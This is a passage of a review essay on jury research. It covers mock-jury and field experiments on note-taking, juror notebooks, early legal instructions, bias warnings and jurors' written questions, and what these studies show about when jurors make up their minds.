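Taking notes without keeping them improved performance by about one standard deviation, whether people used the notebook or blank paper. Keeping notes on blank paper added no reliable benefit, but keeping the notebook roughly doubled the improvement. Notebook users had written down 26% of the information, compared with 15% for people with blank paper, and could find it under its heading. Assignment was not fully random, because participants chose which day to attend and each day of the week had its own condition, though they did not know this when they chose.

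Remembering more made no visible difference to the verdicts. About 46% of participants convicted, regardless of whether or how they had taken notes. Average confidence in the verdict was 65% without notes and 68 to 69% in the four groups with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Notes could have strengthened leanings toward both conviction and acquittal without changing the share of convictions, but confidence would then probably have risen. Since participants gave their views only at the end, and all saw the evidence in the same order, we cannot tell from the data when they made up their minds.

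The notebook might still make notes less one-sided, because a juror who sees an empty space under the defence's heading may try to fill it. But Thorley and colleagues scored the notes for completeness and accuracy, not for which side they favoured.

### The mitochondrial DNA trial

Dann and colleagues used more realistic juries, recruiting 480 people who had reported for jury duty at a courthouse in Wilmington, Delaware, and forming sixty juries of eight. Each jury watched a 70-minute video about a masked man who robbed a bank. Police had found two hairs in a sweatshirt discarded nearby, and their mitochondrial DNA matched the defendant's. This kind of DNA comes only from the mother and identifies people far less precisely than DNA from the cell's nucleus. The experts for both sides agreed that the DNA evidence ruled out at least 99% of the population. The defence expert argued that the FBI's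 estimate of how many people matched was too low, because it left out men whose DNA differed at a single position and whom the test could not exclude.

The experiment had six conditions, with ten juries in each:

- no aids
- notes
- notes and written questions for the experts
- notes and a checklist of the main issues in the DNA evidence
- notes and a juror notebook
- all four aids

The notebook contained the experts' slides, a glossary of DNA terms and a list of witnesses, so it supplied information instead of just headings. The researchers paused the video after each expert so that jurors could submit written questions. Dann decided which questions to allow, and he or Hans telephoned a DNA specialist and wrote down the answer for the jury.

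The estimate of the effect of notes alone comes from comparing ten juries with ten others, because every group with another aid also had notes. According to the Scottish Government review, juror notebooks improved understanding of the DNA evidence, but notes alone did not. Writing seems to help people retain what they hear, but a juror who misunderstands an expert will write down the misunderstanding. Deliberation raised the average score only slightly, from 5.6 correct answers out of 8 to 5.8.

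Even so, 88% of the 400 jurors who were allowed to take notes did so. The figure was 40% among those who had not finished high school and 98% among those with postgraduate education. In recordings of the deliberations, jurors in three-quarters of the note-taking juries referred to their notes, and the only error was a witness's surname. Jurors who took notes were no more likely to vote guilty than those who chose not to, and were no more confident in the verdict they first preferred.

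The researchers did not ask for a verdict until the evidence was over, so they could not observe early commitment. Some of the jurors' answers about the evidence did vary with the verdict they favoured, although five out of six jurors had been allowed to take notes. Both experts had said that the DNA excluded at least 99% of the population. Of the jurors who favoured conviction, 74% agreed with this, compared with 62% of those who favoured acquittal, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The gap was clearer for the statement that the DNA left only a 1 in 57 chance that the defendant was the robber, with which 38% of those favouring conviction and 57% of those favouring acquittal agreed. Jurors' leanings may have affected how they understood the testimony, or their understanding of it may have led them to different verdicts.

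### Does better recall mean less early commitment?

The experiment by Lorek and colleagues bears more directly on the link between memory and verdict. Sixty students watched two trials a week apart, the Bias murder trial and a suit over a car accident, and the order varied between students. For each trial, all the students took notes, handed them in, reached a verdict and then wrote down what they remembered. Their notes contained an average of 41 correct pieces of information in the first week and 48 in the second, but they did not recall reliably more in the second week.

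Lorek and colleagues also counted how many of the most important items each person remembered. The murder trial had sixteen, eight pointing to guilt and eight to innocence. Each additional guilt item recalled multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by 5.35, and each innocence item divided them by about 4.5. In the accident case, only recall of the evidence against the driver reliably predicted the verdict, with each item roughly doubling the odds of finding the driver responsible. The note-takers evidently did not all have the same balanced memory of the trial. There was no group without notes to compare them with, so we can't tell whether notes made memories more or less one-sided.

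The participants gave their verdicts before they recalled the evidence, so their verdicts may have shaped what they remembered, as in Pennington and Hastie's surprise memory test. If people acquit because they have forgotten the evidence of guilt, better notes should help. But if they forget that evidence because they already lean towards acquittal, notes may help only those willing to look up what they would rather overlook. Similarly, in a 2005 experiment by Costabile and Klein, mock jurors who forgot a wiretapped confession were less likely to convict, but people already inclined to acquit may have been more likely to forget it.

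A better memory could even increase the advantage of the side that speaks first. The invented case in the previous section had three items for the plaintiff followed by three equally strong items for the defence, and a juror who shifted each new item towards whichever side was ahead. Suppose that notes leave this distortion alone and only slow forgetting. The outcome then depends on how much of the existing lead fades before each new item:

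| Share of the lead forgotten before each item | Final total (log-odds) | Juror's probability that the plaintiff is right |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | −0.73 | 32% |
| One sixth | 0 | 50% |
| One eighth | +0.50 | 62% |
| None | +2.65 | 93% |

The correct answer is 50%, so as the memory of the juror who forgets a quarter of the lead improves, the juror's estimate at first gets closer to the truth. Once the juror forgets less than one sixth of the lead, further improvement moves the estimate past 50% towards the plaintiff, because forgetting no longer fully offsets the distortion. The numbers are made up, but they show why better recall is weak evidence of a more open mind.

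Notes could help jurors reconsider the evidence as well as remember it. In the Bias trial, a coroner testified that there was no gunshot residue in the dead woman's hair, but admitted rinsing the hair before testing it. A juror who wrote down both facts can later reconsider what the missing residue proves, while one who wrote only "no residue, so she didn't shoot herself" may mistake that inference for the testimony.

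There is some evidence that rereading notes matters. In an experiment on stereotypes, participants judged a man or a woman charged with a stereotypically masculine crime. People who took notes but did not review them were more likely to convict the man than the woman. People who reviewed their notes showed no such bias, and neither did people who took none. The bias came from a stereotype rather than from the first side's evidence, but the result suggests that taking notes without reviewing them can make a bias worse.

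Biesanz, Neuberg and colleagues (1999), in *When interviewers desire accurate impressions*, found that taking notes partly reduced bias in simulated job interviews. They gave false expectations about the applicants to interviewers who were trying to be accurate, and encouraged some of them to take extensive notes. Notes weakened the effect of negative expectations on the overall impression of an applicant, but not on judgments of the specific traits that the false information concerned. If jurors behave the same way, notes might soften a general dislike of a defendant but leave a juror convinced of the specific point that the opening statement stressed.

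Notes also did not protect jurors against false claims made later. In the 2020 experiment, Thorley and colleagues showed the Bias trial to 124 students and let half of them take notes. The students then read a transcript of other people's deliberation. One version contained six false statements that helped the prosecution, such as that a witness had described Bias as bad-tempered. Students who read that version later attributed 31% of the false statements to the trial, whether or not they had notes in front of them. Students who made more of these errors were more likely to convict. The notes were highly accurate but averaged only about 110 words, so a juror who cannot find a claim in them may assume that they failed to write it down.

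It remains unclear whether jurors write down mostly what suits their leaning, although field experiments in real trials found that notes did not favour either side. Researchers could test this in the laboratory with Carlson and Russo's method, letting half the participants take notes and varying which side presents first. Participants' ratings of the evidence would show whether notes reduce distortion, and their notes would show which side's evidence each person recorded.

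## Mock-jury experiments on instructions given before the evidence

Preliminary instructions may change what jurors listen for, whereas notes help them remember what they have heard. Psychologists have tested early instruction in mock trials since the 1970s, and again they mostly measured memory, understanding and verdicts. In two of the experiments, they also stopped people halfway through the trial to ask whether they had made up their minds.

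### What an early instruction tells jurors

For a 1979 mock-jury study, Massachusetts trial judge David Nelson recorded about fifteen minutes of preliminary instructions in an armed-robbery case. Hastie reprints them in *An Empirical Evaluation of Five Methods of Instructing the Jury*. Nelson told jurors that the prosecution had to prove the defendant took property by force or threat and used a dangerous weapon. He explained that the law presumes a defendant innocent and that the prosecution bears the whole burden of proof. At the end he asked the jurors to listen carefully and not to make up their minds until he sent them out to deliberate.

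These messages should affect a juror's story in different ways. Jurors who already know the elements of the crime can look for evidence on each one while the story is still taking shape, instead of matching a finished story to a verdict. Jurors who know the burden of proof learn nothing from it about what happened, but they know where to start and what to do with a story that has gaps. Jurors who are asked to keep an open mind have to work out for themselves how to put off choosing.

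Trial judges have long given the second and third messages. Hastie cites a 1981 Oregon survey in which almost all trial judges gave some preliminary instructions, usually warnings about conduct and a remark on the presumption of innocence. The argument over early instruction is mostly about the elements of the crime, which far fewer judges explained.

### Do legal categories delay a story or shape it?

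Hastie sets out the case against telling jurors the elements of the crime early. Jurors who don't know the possible verdicts may go on gathering facts even-handedly because they have no hypothesis to fit them to. Once the judge has named armed robbery and listed its elements, jurors have a hypothesis, and the prosecution, which goes first, offers evidence for each element in turn. Experiments from the 1970s had found that people who have settled on a hypothesis tend to reason in ways that confirm it. By the time the defence calls its first witness, jurors have heard evidence for every element, and the story may seem complete. Hastie also sees a disadvantage for the jury as a group. Jurors who all listen for the same points may all miss the same details, whereas uninstructed jurors notice different things and can pool them in deliberation.

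Supporters can answer that jurors without legal headings use headings of their own, so they don't listen neutrally either. A juror who knows the elements has a reason to wait if one of them still has no evidence behind it. One trial judge compared the usual practice to sending an assistant into a hardware store and naming the tool only after the assistant has come out. Some supporters added that jurors decide after the first few witnesses anyway, so they should know the law by then. Hastie disagreed that jurors decide that early, and later questionnaires from Arizona, in which nearly half of jurors said they decided during deliberation, support him.

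The supporters' answer works best if the judge names the elements that are in dispute, because jurors attend to the elements they are given whether or not the parties disagree about them. In the Massachusetts case, hardly anyone doubted that a robbery had taken place, and the question was whether the defendant was the robber. Yet Nelson spent a good part of the early instruction on what counts as a dangerous weapon, including a wooden block made to look like a gun. Other juries in the study took a sheet of three questions into deliberation, one of which asked whether the robbery was armed. Hastie watched some of them spend a long time on that question, although credible witnesses had largely settled it. One unusual jury accounted for most of the difference in the counts.

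By the middle of a trial, jurors who know the elements should be more likely to have picked a side than jurors who don't if the critics are right, and less likely if the supporters are right.

### The burden of proof before or after the evidence

The Scottish Government review notes that Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman's 1979 experiment tested only instructions on the burden and standard of proof, not on the elements of the offence. In the design Hastie describes, college students watched a one-hour video of a criminal trial and heard the instructions before the evidence, after it or not at all. Those who heard them first were much less likely to convict than those in either of the other groups.

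The early group apparently found the same proof less convincing, rather than demanding more of it. They were less confident that the defendant had committed the acts, but their own standard for conviction was no higher. So an instruction that contained no facts about the case seems to have changed how they judged the evidence.

Predecisional distortion could produce this result. In the invented case of three items for each side, suppose that the prosecution goes first, the juror forgets nothing, and the burden-of-proof instruction shifts the juror's log-odds half a point towards the defence.

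| When the juror hears the instruction | Final total (log-odds) | Probability that the prosecution is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | +2.65 | 93% |
| After the evidence | +2.15 | 90% |
| Before the evidence | +1.16 | 76% |

The instruction cuts the prosecution's final lead by about a point and a half if the juror hears it before the evidence, but by only half a point if the juror hears it afterwards. This is because the juror's distortion enlarges any starting lead by a fifth with each of the six items of evidence. A head start of 0.89 for the defence would cancel the prosecution's advantage from going first and bring the juror back to 50%.

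The lower conviction rate is therefore poor evidence of an open mind. A juror who begins on the defendant's side also has an early leaning, though criminal law encourages it and it offsets the advantage of the side that speaks first. The offset is much weaker in civil trials, where a plaintiff usually needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. We can't tell from the final judgments Hastie reports whether the groups began to differ at the first witness or much later.

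Kassin and Wrightsman also found that the students who heard the instructions last remembered less of the trial. Hastie gave this result little weight because only those students heard a speech between the evidence and the memory test. The same flaw affects several later experiments.

### Complex civil trials

ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois published an experiment on early instruction in 1993, a year before their test of notes in the toxic tort case. It also varied how technical the evidence was, and jurors who heard the law first remembered more of the evidence. ForsterLee and Horowitz repeated the test in 1997 with a more realistic trial and added note-taking. According to the Scottish Government review, 120 people from the community watched a 70-minute video and did not deliberate. Those who heard the law before the evidence remembered more than those who heard it afterwards, and were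 better at telling plaintiffs with stronger claims from those with weaker ones. People who heard the law first and took notes did best at both, perhaps because knowing the legal questions helped them decide what to write down.

Fitzgerald's experiment in 2000, which used a two-hour civil trial and 124 people, gave a similar result for memory. Early instruction helped people aged 55 to 75 the most. But neither Fitzgerald nor ForsterLee and Horowitz included a group that heard the law both before and after the evidence, as most real jurors would. The late group again heard the judge's speech between the last witness and the memory test. That delay could explain some of the gap in recall, and perhaps some of the gap in the awards, if people forgot which plaintiff had suffered what.

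Other experiments found less evidence that early instructions help. Elwork, Sales and Alfini compared early, late and repeated instructions in 1977 with 154 people and a three-hour trial. Hastie reports that the study found no reliable effect on memory, although the Scottish Government review lists it among those that agree with ForsterLee and Horowitz. Cruse and Browne found no effect on recall in 1987, but their participants only read a booklet about the trial.

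Bourgeois, Horowitz and colleagues (1995) found a possible drawback of early instruction. In the second of their two experiments, it biased jurors towards the plaintiff when the evidence was technically difficult, but led to more systematic thinking when the evidence was easier to follow. This is the strongest support for the critics in these experiments. Jurors who cannot judge the experts' reasoning may instead check whether someone has testified on each element of the claim, and the plaintiff's witnesses testify first. Another possible explanation is that hearing the judge lay out the grounds for a claim makes it seem more respectable, regardless of the order of the evidence. An experiment in which the defence sometimes went first could distinguish between these explanations.

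### The Middlesex County juries

The study for which Nelson recorded the instructions used whole juries. Hastie's team formed 53 six-person juries from people who had reported for jury duty in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. Each jury watched a film of about ninety minutes re-enacting a real armed-robbery trial, then deliberated on camera. Every jury heard the usual instructions after the evidence, and all but the control group had one addition.

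| Addition to the usual instructions | Not guilty | Guilty of armed robbery | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Early instruction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Written copy for deliberation | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Sheet of special questions | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Notebooks | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The verdicts did not differ reliably between the groups, but with ten or eleven juries in each, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. Most of the juries that reached no verdict had run out of time.

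Early instruction made almost no difference to memory. Jurors who received it averaged 9.8 on questions about the testimony and 6.2 on questions about the law, compared with 9.7 and 6.1 in the control group. The clearest difference was in what the juries discussed. Juries instructed early mentioned the presumption of innocence an average of 6.4 times, compared with 3.5 in the control group, and reasonable doubt 22 times, compared with 12, but they mentioned the elements of robbery hardly more often. All the other additions also increased discussion of reasonable doubt, so only the difference for the presumption of innocence suggests an effect particular to early instruction. Hastie made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, and a few would look significant by chance.

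The early-instruction group said on average that a juror must be 81% certain to convict, and the control group said 76%, but the difference was not statistically significant. As in Kassin and Wrightsman's experiment, hearing about the burden of proof early did not clearly increase the certainty jurors required.

Hastie was more impressed by the written copies. Juries with the text in front of them settled questions about the law by checking it instead of arguing at length, and they rated this aid the most useful. Notes did worse than most later experiments would suggest. Juries with notebooks made no more errors than the others, but they corrected only 29% of their errors, compared with 66% in the control group. Jurors spent time reading their notes instead of talking to one another, and sometimes introduced errors from them. Written mistakes may be harder to correct than remembered ones,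 as critics of note-taking had feared. Hastie advised against notes in short, simple criminal trials but declined to extend that advice to complex ones.

Nobody asked these jurors for an opinion until the evidence was over. Hastie suspected that early instruction had effects too subtle for a questionnaire after deliberation to detect, and had already begun research using interviews with individual jurors during the trial.

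### Asking jurors halfway through

In a 1991 experiment described in the Scottish Government review, Vicki Smith asked mock jurors midway through a trial whether they had formed a view about the verdict. The 125 participants, who were students and people from the community, watched a two-and-a-half-hour video of a homicide trial and did not deliberate. They heard the law before the evidence, after it, both times or never. Those who had already heard the law when Smith asked were significantly more likely to have put off deciding.

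At that point in the trial, her four groups amounted to two, people who had heard the law and people who had not, whether or not they would hear it later. If the two groups were about equal in size, the difference between them must have been about 15 percentage points or more to be statistically significant, so the effect was probably not trivial.

The reason they waited is less clear. Smith's participants did poorly on every test of the law, which included deciding whether defendants in ten new scenarios were guilty of murder, manslaughter or nothing. Those who heard the law twice did better than those who heard it only at the end, but those who heard it only at the start did not. Early instruction also did not improve memory for the evidence, and Smith suggested that people had not understood the law well enough to organise testimony around it. If so, supporters of early instruction were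 right that it makes jurors wait but may have been wrong about why, because jurors can't wait for evidence on a legal element they haven't understood. Participants may have waited because hearing the law first made them expect a hard decision. They may also have guessed that a good juror would answer "not yet".

Bourgeois and colleagues asked a better question in the first of their 1995 experiments. Halfway through the trial, they asked people which side they favoured or whether they were still undecided, which let them admit to a leaning. People who had heard the law were no more likely to have taken a side than those who had not. But there were only 86 participants, and the trial was an audiotape. With 43 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two percentages can reach 21 points, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction.

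Accounts of the same experiment differ on whether early instruction helped jurors distinguish among the plaintiffs in their final awards. The Scottish Government review reports that it did not. Bourgeois and colleagues write in their own summary that it did for jurors who had not deliberated, while jurors who heard the law afterwards made no such distinction, with or without deliberation.

The evidence suggests that learning the law early does not make jurors decide sooner. One experiment found that early instruction delayed decisions, and the other found no difference. This support is thin because it comes from one question in each of two laboratory trials. Real trials, such as those to which Heuer and Penrod (1989) randomly assigned early instructions in *Instructing Jurors*, usually last much longer. Critics also claim that legal categories shape the story while jurors still think of themselves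 as undecided. Neither result rules this out, since someone can truthfully answer "undecided" at the midpoint after reading every item so far as slightly better for the plaintiff than it was. The bias that Bourgeois and colleagues found with technical evidence could be an example. Carlson and Russo's method could test the claim directly if half the participants learned the legal elements before the evidence.

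### Warnings against bias

More recent experiments have concentrated on warnings, mostly about prejudices that jurors bring to court. The results may not apply to warnings about leanings that jurors form during the trial, because a judge could give those warnings before the leanings form, whereas the prejudices already exist.

*Mitigating Jurors' Racial Biases* (2015) describes an experiment on instructions meant to reduce bias against Black defendants, some of which reminded jurors of their belief in equality. The evidence was deliberately ambiguous, and mock jurors who received such instructions before it gave lower judgments of guilt than those who received them afterwards. The result is in the same direction as Kassin and Wrightsman's and is hard to interpret for the same reason. Because the study measured judgments of Black defendants, either weaker prejudice or a general reluctance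 to convict could have lowered them.

Another mock-jury experiment, *Can Explicit Instructions Reduce Expressions of Implicit Bias*, found that a warning about unconscious bias subtly changed how people rated the strength of the defence's case but had no significant effect on their verdicts, their confidence or the sentences they chose. The usual bias also did not appear in this sample, so the warning may have had little to correct.

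*Inoculation in the Courtroom* (2026) varied the timing more finely. Inoculation is the idea that people resist a misleading argument better if warned about it in advance. In this experiment, 250 Australians watched or read a mock rape trial in which the judge explained that victims often freeze and do not resist.

The judge gave four groups this direction before the complainant's cross-examination, during it, after it, or both before and after. A fifth group never heard it. Timing had no significant effect on verdicts or on how believable people found the complainant. People who accepted more myths about rape were less likely to convict. With about fifty people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also varied the timing only around the cross-examination, not around all the evidence. In *When trial interventions are likely to reduce the impact of rape myths*,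 Helm, Greenhalgh and colleagues say the wider research on correcting such beliefs is inconsistent.

Courts may be able to do more than give a bare instruction. In two studies reported in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (2025), mock jurors who received a package of extra measures along with the judge's usual instruction to ignore improper evidence convicted significantly less often than those who received the usual instruction alone. These jurors knew which testimony to ignore. Carlson and Russo's proposed warning to avoid even a slight leaning would be harder to follow, because jurors would first have to notice that they had begun to lean.

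## Notes, questions and preliminary instructions tested in real trials

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the psychologists Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod moved tests of these procedures from the laboratory to real trials. They persuaded judges to choose at random which juries could take notes, submit written questions or hear more of the law at the start. Their main results concern memory, satisfaction and disruption rather than when jurors made up their minds. The questions that Arizona jurors wrote while witnesses were still testifying are better clues to when jurors decide.

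### What random assignment can settle

Judges who are free to choose may let jurors ask questions mainly in long trials with difficult expert testimony. If those jurors then seem confused, the cause may be the difficulty of the case rather than the questions. A field experiment assigns procedures to real trials at random, so hard cases should be about as common in trials that allow questions as in trials that don't.

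However, differences between trials average out only over many trials. Jurors in the same trial hear the same witnesses, so an expert who is hard to follow can confuse all of them. Twelve questionnaires from one trial therefore provide much less information about a procedure than twelve from different trials.

ForsterLee and colleagues could say which plaintiffs in their toxic tort case deserved more because they had chosen the case for that purpose. Nobody knows the correct verdict in a real trial, so Heuer and Penrod asked each trial judge what verdict he or she would have given and counted how often the jury agreed. Agreement with the judge is a reasonable check for wild verdicts but a poor one for early commitment, because the judge heard the evidence in the same order as the jury and both could have settled on the plaintiff's story in the first week.

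Most of the other results come from questionnaires people filled in after the trial, and jurors can't report distortion they never noticed. Trial judges also volunteered for the research rather than being chosen at random, and jurors who were allowed to take notes decided for themselves whether to take them.

### Notes in court

Heuer and Penrod (1988, *Increasing Jurors' Participation In Trials*) randomly assigned whether jurors could take notes and whether they could submit written questions in 34 civil and 33 criminal trials in Wisconsin. Fullin and Myse (1987, *We Can Improve the Quality of Jury Deliberations*) describe what appears to be the same project and count 28 volunteer judges in 16 counties. A later national study covered 75 civil and 85 criminal trials in state and federal courts. It involved 103 trial judges, and 81% of the jurors returned their questionnaires (Heuer and Penrod,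 1994, *Trial Complexity*).

Notes did not improve recall in either study, which is surprising because they did in many laboratory experiments. In Wisconsin, 172 of the 260 jurors who were allowed to take notes did so, and they scored no better than other jurors on multiple-choice questions about the trial. The Scottish Government review attributes this to how the test was run. Jurors could take the questionnaire home, completed it an average of 2.1 days after the trial, and did not have their notes with them.

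The missing notes can't be the whole explanation, because mock jurors who hand in their notes usually still remember more. The type of question may have mattered too. Thorley and colleagues, who tested trial-ordered notebooks, found large benefits when people had to write down what they remembered but little difference when they only had to say whether a statement was true. In a multiple-choice test, people also only have to recognise an answer they are given.

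For the national study, Heuer and Penrod had jurors complete the questionnaire before they left the courtroom, but asked them only how well they thought they remembered the evidence. Jurors with and without notes gave similar answers. Since people are poor judges of their own memory, this is weak evidence about whether notes help jurors remember.

Heuer and Penrod (1996), in *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking*, report that the feared harms of note-taking did not appear in either study. The notes were accurate, did not distract jurors, did not favour either side and did not give note-takers undue influence over other jurors. In the national trials, jurors wrote proportionally more about the defence's case than about the prosecution's, although the defence presented its case last.

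That is mildly encouraging about early commitment, since one might expect jurors who had decided by the end of the prosecution's case to stop taking notes. But a juror can write down a defence witness's words to look for flaws in them. Averages can also hide one-sided notes. If half the jurors recorded mainly what helped the plaintiff and the other half mainly what helped the defendant, the combined notes would look balanced.

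Published accounts disagree on whether taking notes makes jurors more satisfied with the trial. Heuer and Penrod wrote in 1988 that it did, but in their 1996 summary of both studies they wrote that it did not. Dann and Hans report that jurors who took notes were somewhat more satisfied than the others. But those jurors chose to take notes, and they may have been more satisfied because they were keener to begin with.

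### Early instructions in the Wisconsin trials

Heuer and Penrod also used the 67 Wisconsin trials to test preliminary instructions and written copies of the final instructions, again assigning both at random. They found that preliminary instructions neither improved recall nor reduced confusion, but the instructions did not greatly burden trial judges, and jurors who received them were more satisfied. They also found that preliminary instructions helped jurors follow the law when deciding, which is what supporters had most wanted, but the evidence for this benefit is thin. According to the Scottish Government review, jurors in criminal trials who had heard the law early scored slightly higher on a test of the law, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

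Written copies of the instructions did not help jurors remember them, at least by the time they filled in the questionnaire. The copies did seem to reduce arguments about what the trial judge had said, as they had in Hastie's Middlesex County juries.

The Wisconsin trials showed that trial judges can explain the law early without much trouble. None of these findings show whether jurors who heard the law early waited longer before choosing a side. The only direct evidence on that is still the midpoint question that Smith and Bourgeois each put to mock jurors.

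### Questions in the same trials

Jurors who were allowed to ask questions asked few. In Wisconsin, 33 juries submitted a total of 88 questions. The lawyers objected to 15, and the trial judge upheld every objection. In the national study, 51 of the 71 juries that could ask questions did so. One jury submitted 65 questions, but only three juries averaged two or more per hour of trial.

Heuer and Penrod found that asking questions eased jurors' doubts about the evidence and helped them understand the facts and issues, especially when the evidence or the law was complex. The questions did not bring out important matters the lawyers had missed, though supporters had hoped they would. Heuer and Penrod also reported that jurors were no more satisfied with the trial.

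The improvement in understanding is mostly self-reported, and jurors' reports may be unreliable. In the mock trial about mitochondrial DNA, almost three-quarters of the jurors who could question the experts said that this helped them understand the evidence. But when Dann and colleagues tested them, they understood it no better than jurors who could neither ask questions nor take notes.

Lawyers had worried that jurors' questions would surprise them and upset their plans, but Dann and Hans report that the data did not support the fear of unfair surprise. Mott (2003), in *The Current Debate on Juror Questions*, a review by a court researcher, adds that lawyers were willing to object and that jurors were neither angry nor embarrassed when an objection succeeded. Lawyers and trial judges had a higher opinion of the procedure after trying it. Another worry was that jurors would dwell on the answers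 to their own questions, but jurors estimated that they spent about fifteen minutes on those answers, or a tenth of their deliberations.

Heuer and Penrod looked for signs of partisanship in how jurors rated the lawyers. A juror who has become one side's advocate should think less of the other side's lawyer, but on average, jurors who could ask questions rated both lawyers more highly. This is weaker evidence of neutrality than it seems, because jurors who favored opposite sides would cancel out in each lawyer's average. The gap between each juror's ratings of the two lawyers would be a better measure.

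Letting jurors ask questions also showed no overall effect on verdicts or on how often juries agreed with the trial judge, but only a large effect would have been detectable. In the national study, 71 juries could ask questions and 89 could not. If juries and trial judges agree about three-quarters of the time, a difference between groups of that size has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Questions could therefore have moved one jury in ten towards or away from the trial judge's view without the study detecting it.

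Mott mentions that jurors felt surer of their verdict when the trial judge had let them ask questions. That confidence is welcome if it comes from filling a gap in the evidence, but it could also count against questions, because distortion grew with confidence in Carlson and Russo's experiments. A juror who gets a satisfying answer may listen less carefully to later evidence.

### What Arizona jurors asked

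Diamond, Rose and colleagues (2006), in *Juror Questions During Trial*, examined all 829 questions that jurors submitted in fifty civil trials in Tucson, which researchers had recorded to evaluate Arizona's discussion rule. They also had the testimony and deliberations, so they could work out what an obscure question was about. For example, one juror asked how tall a certain man was, which made sense only to someone who knew that an expert had used him as a stand-in for the plaintiff when reconstructing the accident.

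Jurors asked at least one question in 48 of the 50 trials, with a median of ten questions a trial. The procedure took 33.6 minutes on average, and the trial judge's private discussions with the lawyers took up nearly half of that time. Trial judges allowed answers to 632 questions, or 76%.

| What jurors asked about | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and background facts | 28.1% | When did the witness move to that address? |
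| A way to check a claim | 42.0% | Did an X-ray show the injury the expert said she could feel? |
| Motive or character | 16.5% | Why did the employer not dismiss a troublesome employee earlier? |
| A witness's credentials or experience | 2.9% | How many such illnesses has the expert diagnosed? |
| The plaintiff's future condition | 4.2% | How long would treatment take? |
| Insurance, the running of the lawsuit, or unclear | 6.3% | What was the date of the deposition? |

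Diamond and colleagues call the largest group of jurors' questions cross-checking. Jurors know that most witnesses have a stake in the outcome, so they look for evidence that is harder to distort, such as a scan, a photograph or a safety code. They might also compare a person's behaviour across occasions. In a suit over emotional harm at an office, a juror asked whether a colleague had ever heard the defendant yell at anyone else. Trial judges allowed 83% of these questions but disallowed some of the most natural ones, such as whether the police had given either driver a ticket. They allowed none about insurance, which the rules of evidence usually keep from the jury.

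Jurors questioned expert testimony rather than simply deferring to it. They asked nearly half of the experts who testified in person at least one question. Of the 257 questions for experts, only 15 were about their credentials or experience, and most dealt with what the expert had said. For instance, a juror asked an engineer how he could be sure a man had hit his shoulder without knowing how the man was sitting or what he weighed.

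The questions also followed the legal dispute. Where the defendant contested everything, half of the questions were about whether someone had been careless. In the four trials where only the amount of money was in dispute and jurors asked questions, 88% were about the plaintiff's losses. Yet Diamond and colleagues say these jurors heard little or nothing about the specific law until the end of the trial, even though Arizona's reformers had wanted fuller early instructions. Jurors evidently work out a good deal about the dispute from the lawyers' opening statements and common sense, which may be why preliminary instructions made so little difference in Wisconsin.

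Common sense was not always enough for the jurors. One juror, told that the defendant had admitted negligence but still denied responsibility, wrote, "How can you be negligent and not be at fault?" A negligent defendant is responsible only if the negligence also caused the injury. The trial judge replied only that he might say more later if the juror still had a question about the definitions. A clear explanation at the start could have prevented this kind of confusion.

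### How the answers figured in deliberation

In deliberation, jurors explicitly mentioned only 11% of the questions they had submitted. Juries allowed to discuss the case during the trial mentioned 8.9%, compared with 15.9% for juries that were not, because they had already talked about some of the answers. Jurors mentioned unanswered questions as often as answered ones, but mostly in passing, and they seldom seemed offended that the trial judge had rejected a question.

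The answer to a juror's question could matter even when nobody said where it came from. In one malpractice suit, the plaintiff blamed his partial paralysis on his treatment, while a defence expert blamed an infection or other ailments. A juror asked how soon paralysis would appear after nerve damage, and the expert said it would appear at once. The jurors returned to this point three times without mentioning the question. They reasoned that the symptoms had come too late for the treatment to be the cause, and found for the defendant.

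This is how questions are supposed to help. The juror asked about a fact on which both stories depended, and the answer gave the jury a reason to choose between them. The example shows that the answer was useful, but not that it changed the verdict. If most of the jury already doubted the plaintiff by then, the answer may just have given them a better argument for a verdict they would have reached anyway. Diamond and colleagues also point out that some topics would have come up in deliberation even if no juror had asked about them.

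### Missing facts or a favoured story?

Diamond and colleagues counted a question as argumentative if it tended to favour one side and either its answer was predictable or the juror assumed that the witness had no reasonable answer. One juror asked a plaintiff why he had waited until the next day to see a doctor if the collision was so hard. Another asked the expert for an overweight plaintiff whether losing weight would help people with bad knees. Only 69 of the 829 questions (8.3%) were argumentative.

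Thirty juries submitted no argumentative questions, ten submitted one each, and the other ten submitted 59 in total. One of those last ten juries submitted ten, of which a single juror probably wrote eight, and the other nine averaged more than five. Witnesses who drew more than ten questions also drew over half of the argumentative ones, so a trial judge who sees many questions for one witness has some reason to look at them more closely.

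The remaining 92% could in principle have brought an answer that the juror did not expect. That possibility matters more than why the juror asked. A juror who suspects a plaintiff of exaggerating may ask what the X-ray showed to test that suspicion, and the answer may be that it showed a fracture. Many questions about people's motives also look like attempts to complete a story, as the story model predicts. For example, a juror who can't understand why an employer kept a bad employee has noticed a gap in the employer's account and wants to know whether there is an explanation.

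A juror who has decided early can still ask open questions, and each may be fair even if the juror is seeking only what hurts one side. To detect this, researchers would need to know which side each juror favoured when writing the question, and whether the answer changed that. Diamond and colleagues had unsigned questions and no record of which side jurors favoured when they wrote them. All fifty juries were allowed to ask questions, so there was no comparison group that couldn't.

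Mott's larger collection, 2,271 questions from civil and criminal trials in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Washington, D.C., has similar limits. By her coding, about 3% asked a witness to clear up a conflict in the testimony, compared with the 42% that Diamond and colleagues classed as cross-checking. The categories differ, however, and Mott had to judge most questions without a transcript, when wording alone can mislead. For example, one juror asked a police officer why he had stopped a short Black woman when he had been told that the suspect was six feet three. The question could be an accusation or a request for the fact that would explain the arrest.

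### The charge that questions make jurors advocates

Courts that oppose letting jurors question witnesses raise a similar concern about early commitment. In 1995, a federal appeals court warned that jurors who frame questions throughout a trial "may prematurely evaluate the evidence" and take a position before they have heard everything. Another federal judge had earlier called juror questioning a "gross distortion of the adversary system". In 2001, an Ohio appeals court held that the practice is so prejudicial that a defendant need not show actual harm. The following year, Minnesota's supreme court overturned a conviction because jurors had questioned witnesses, and barred the practice in criminal trials.

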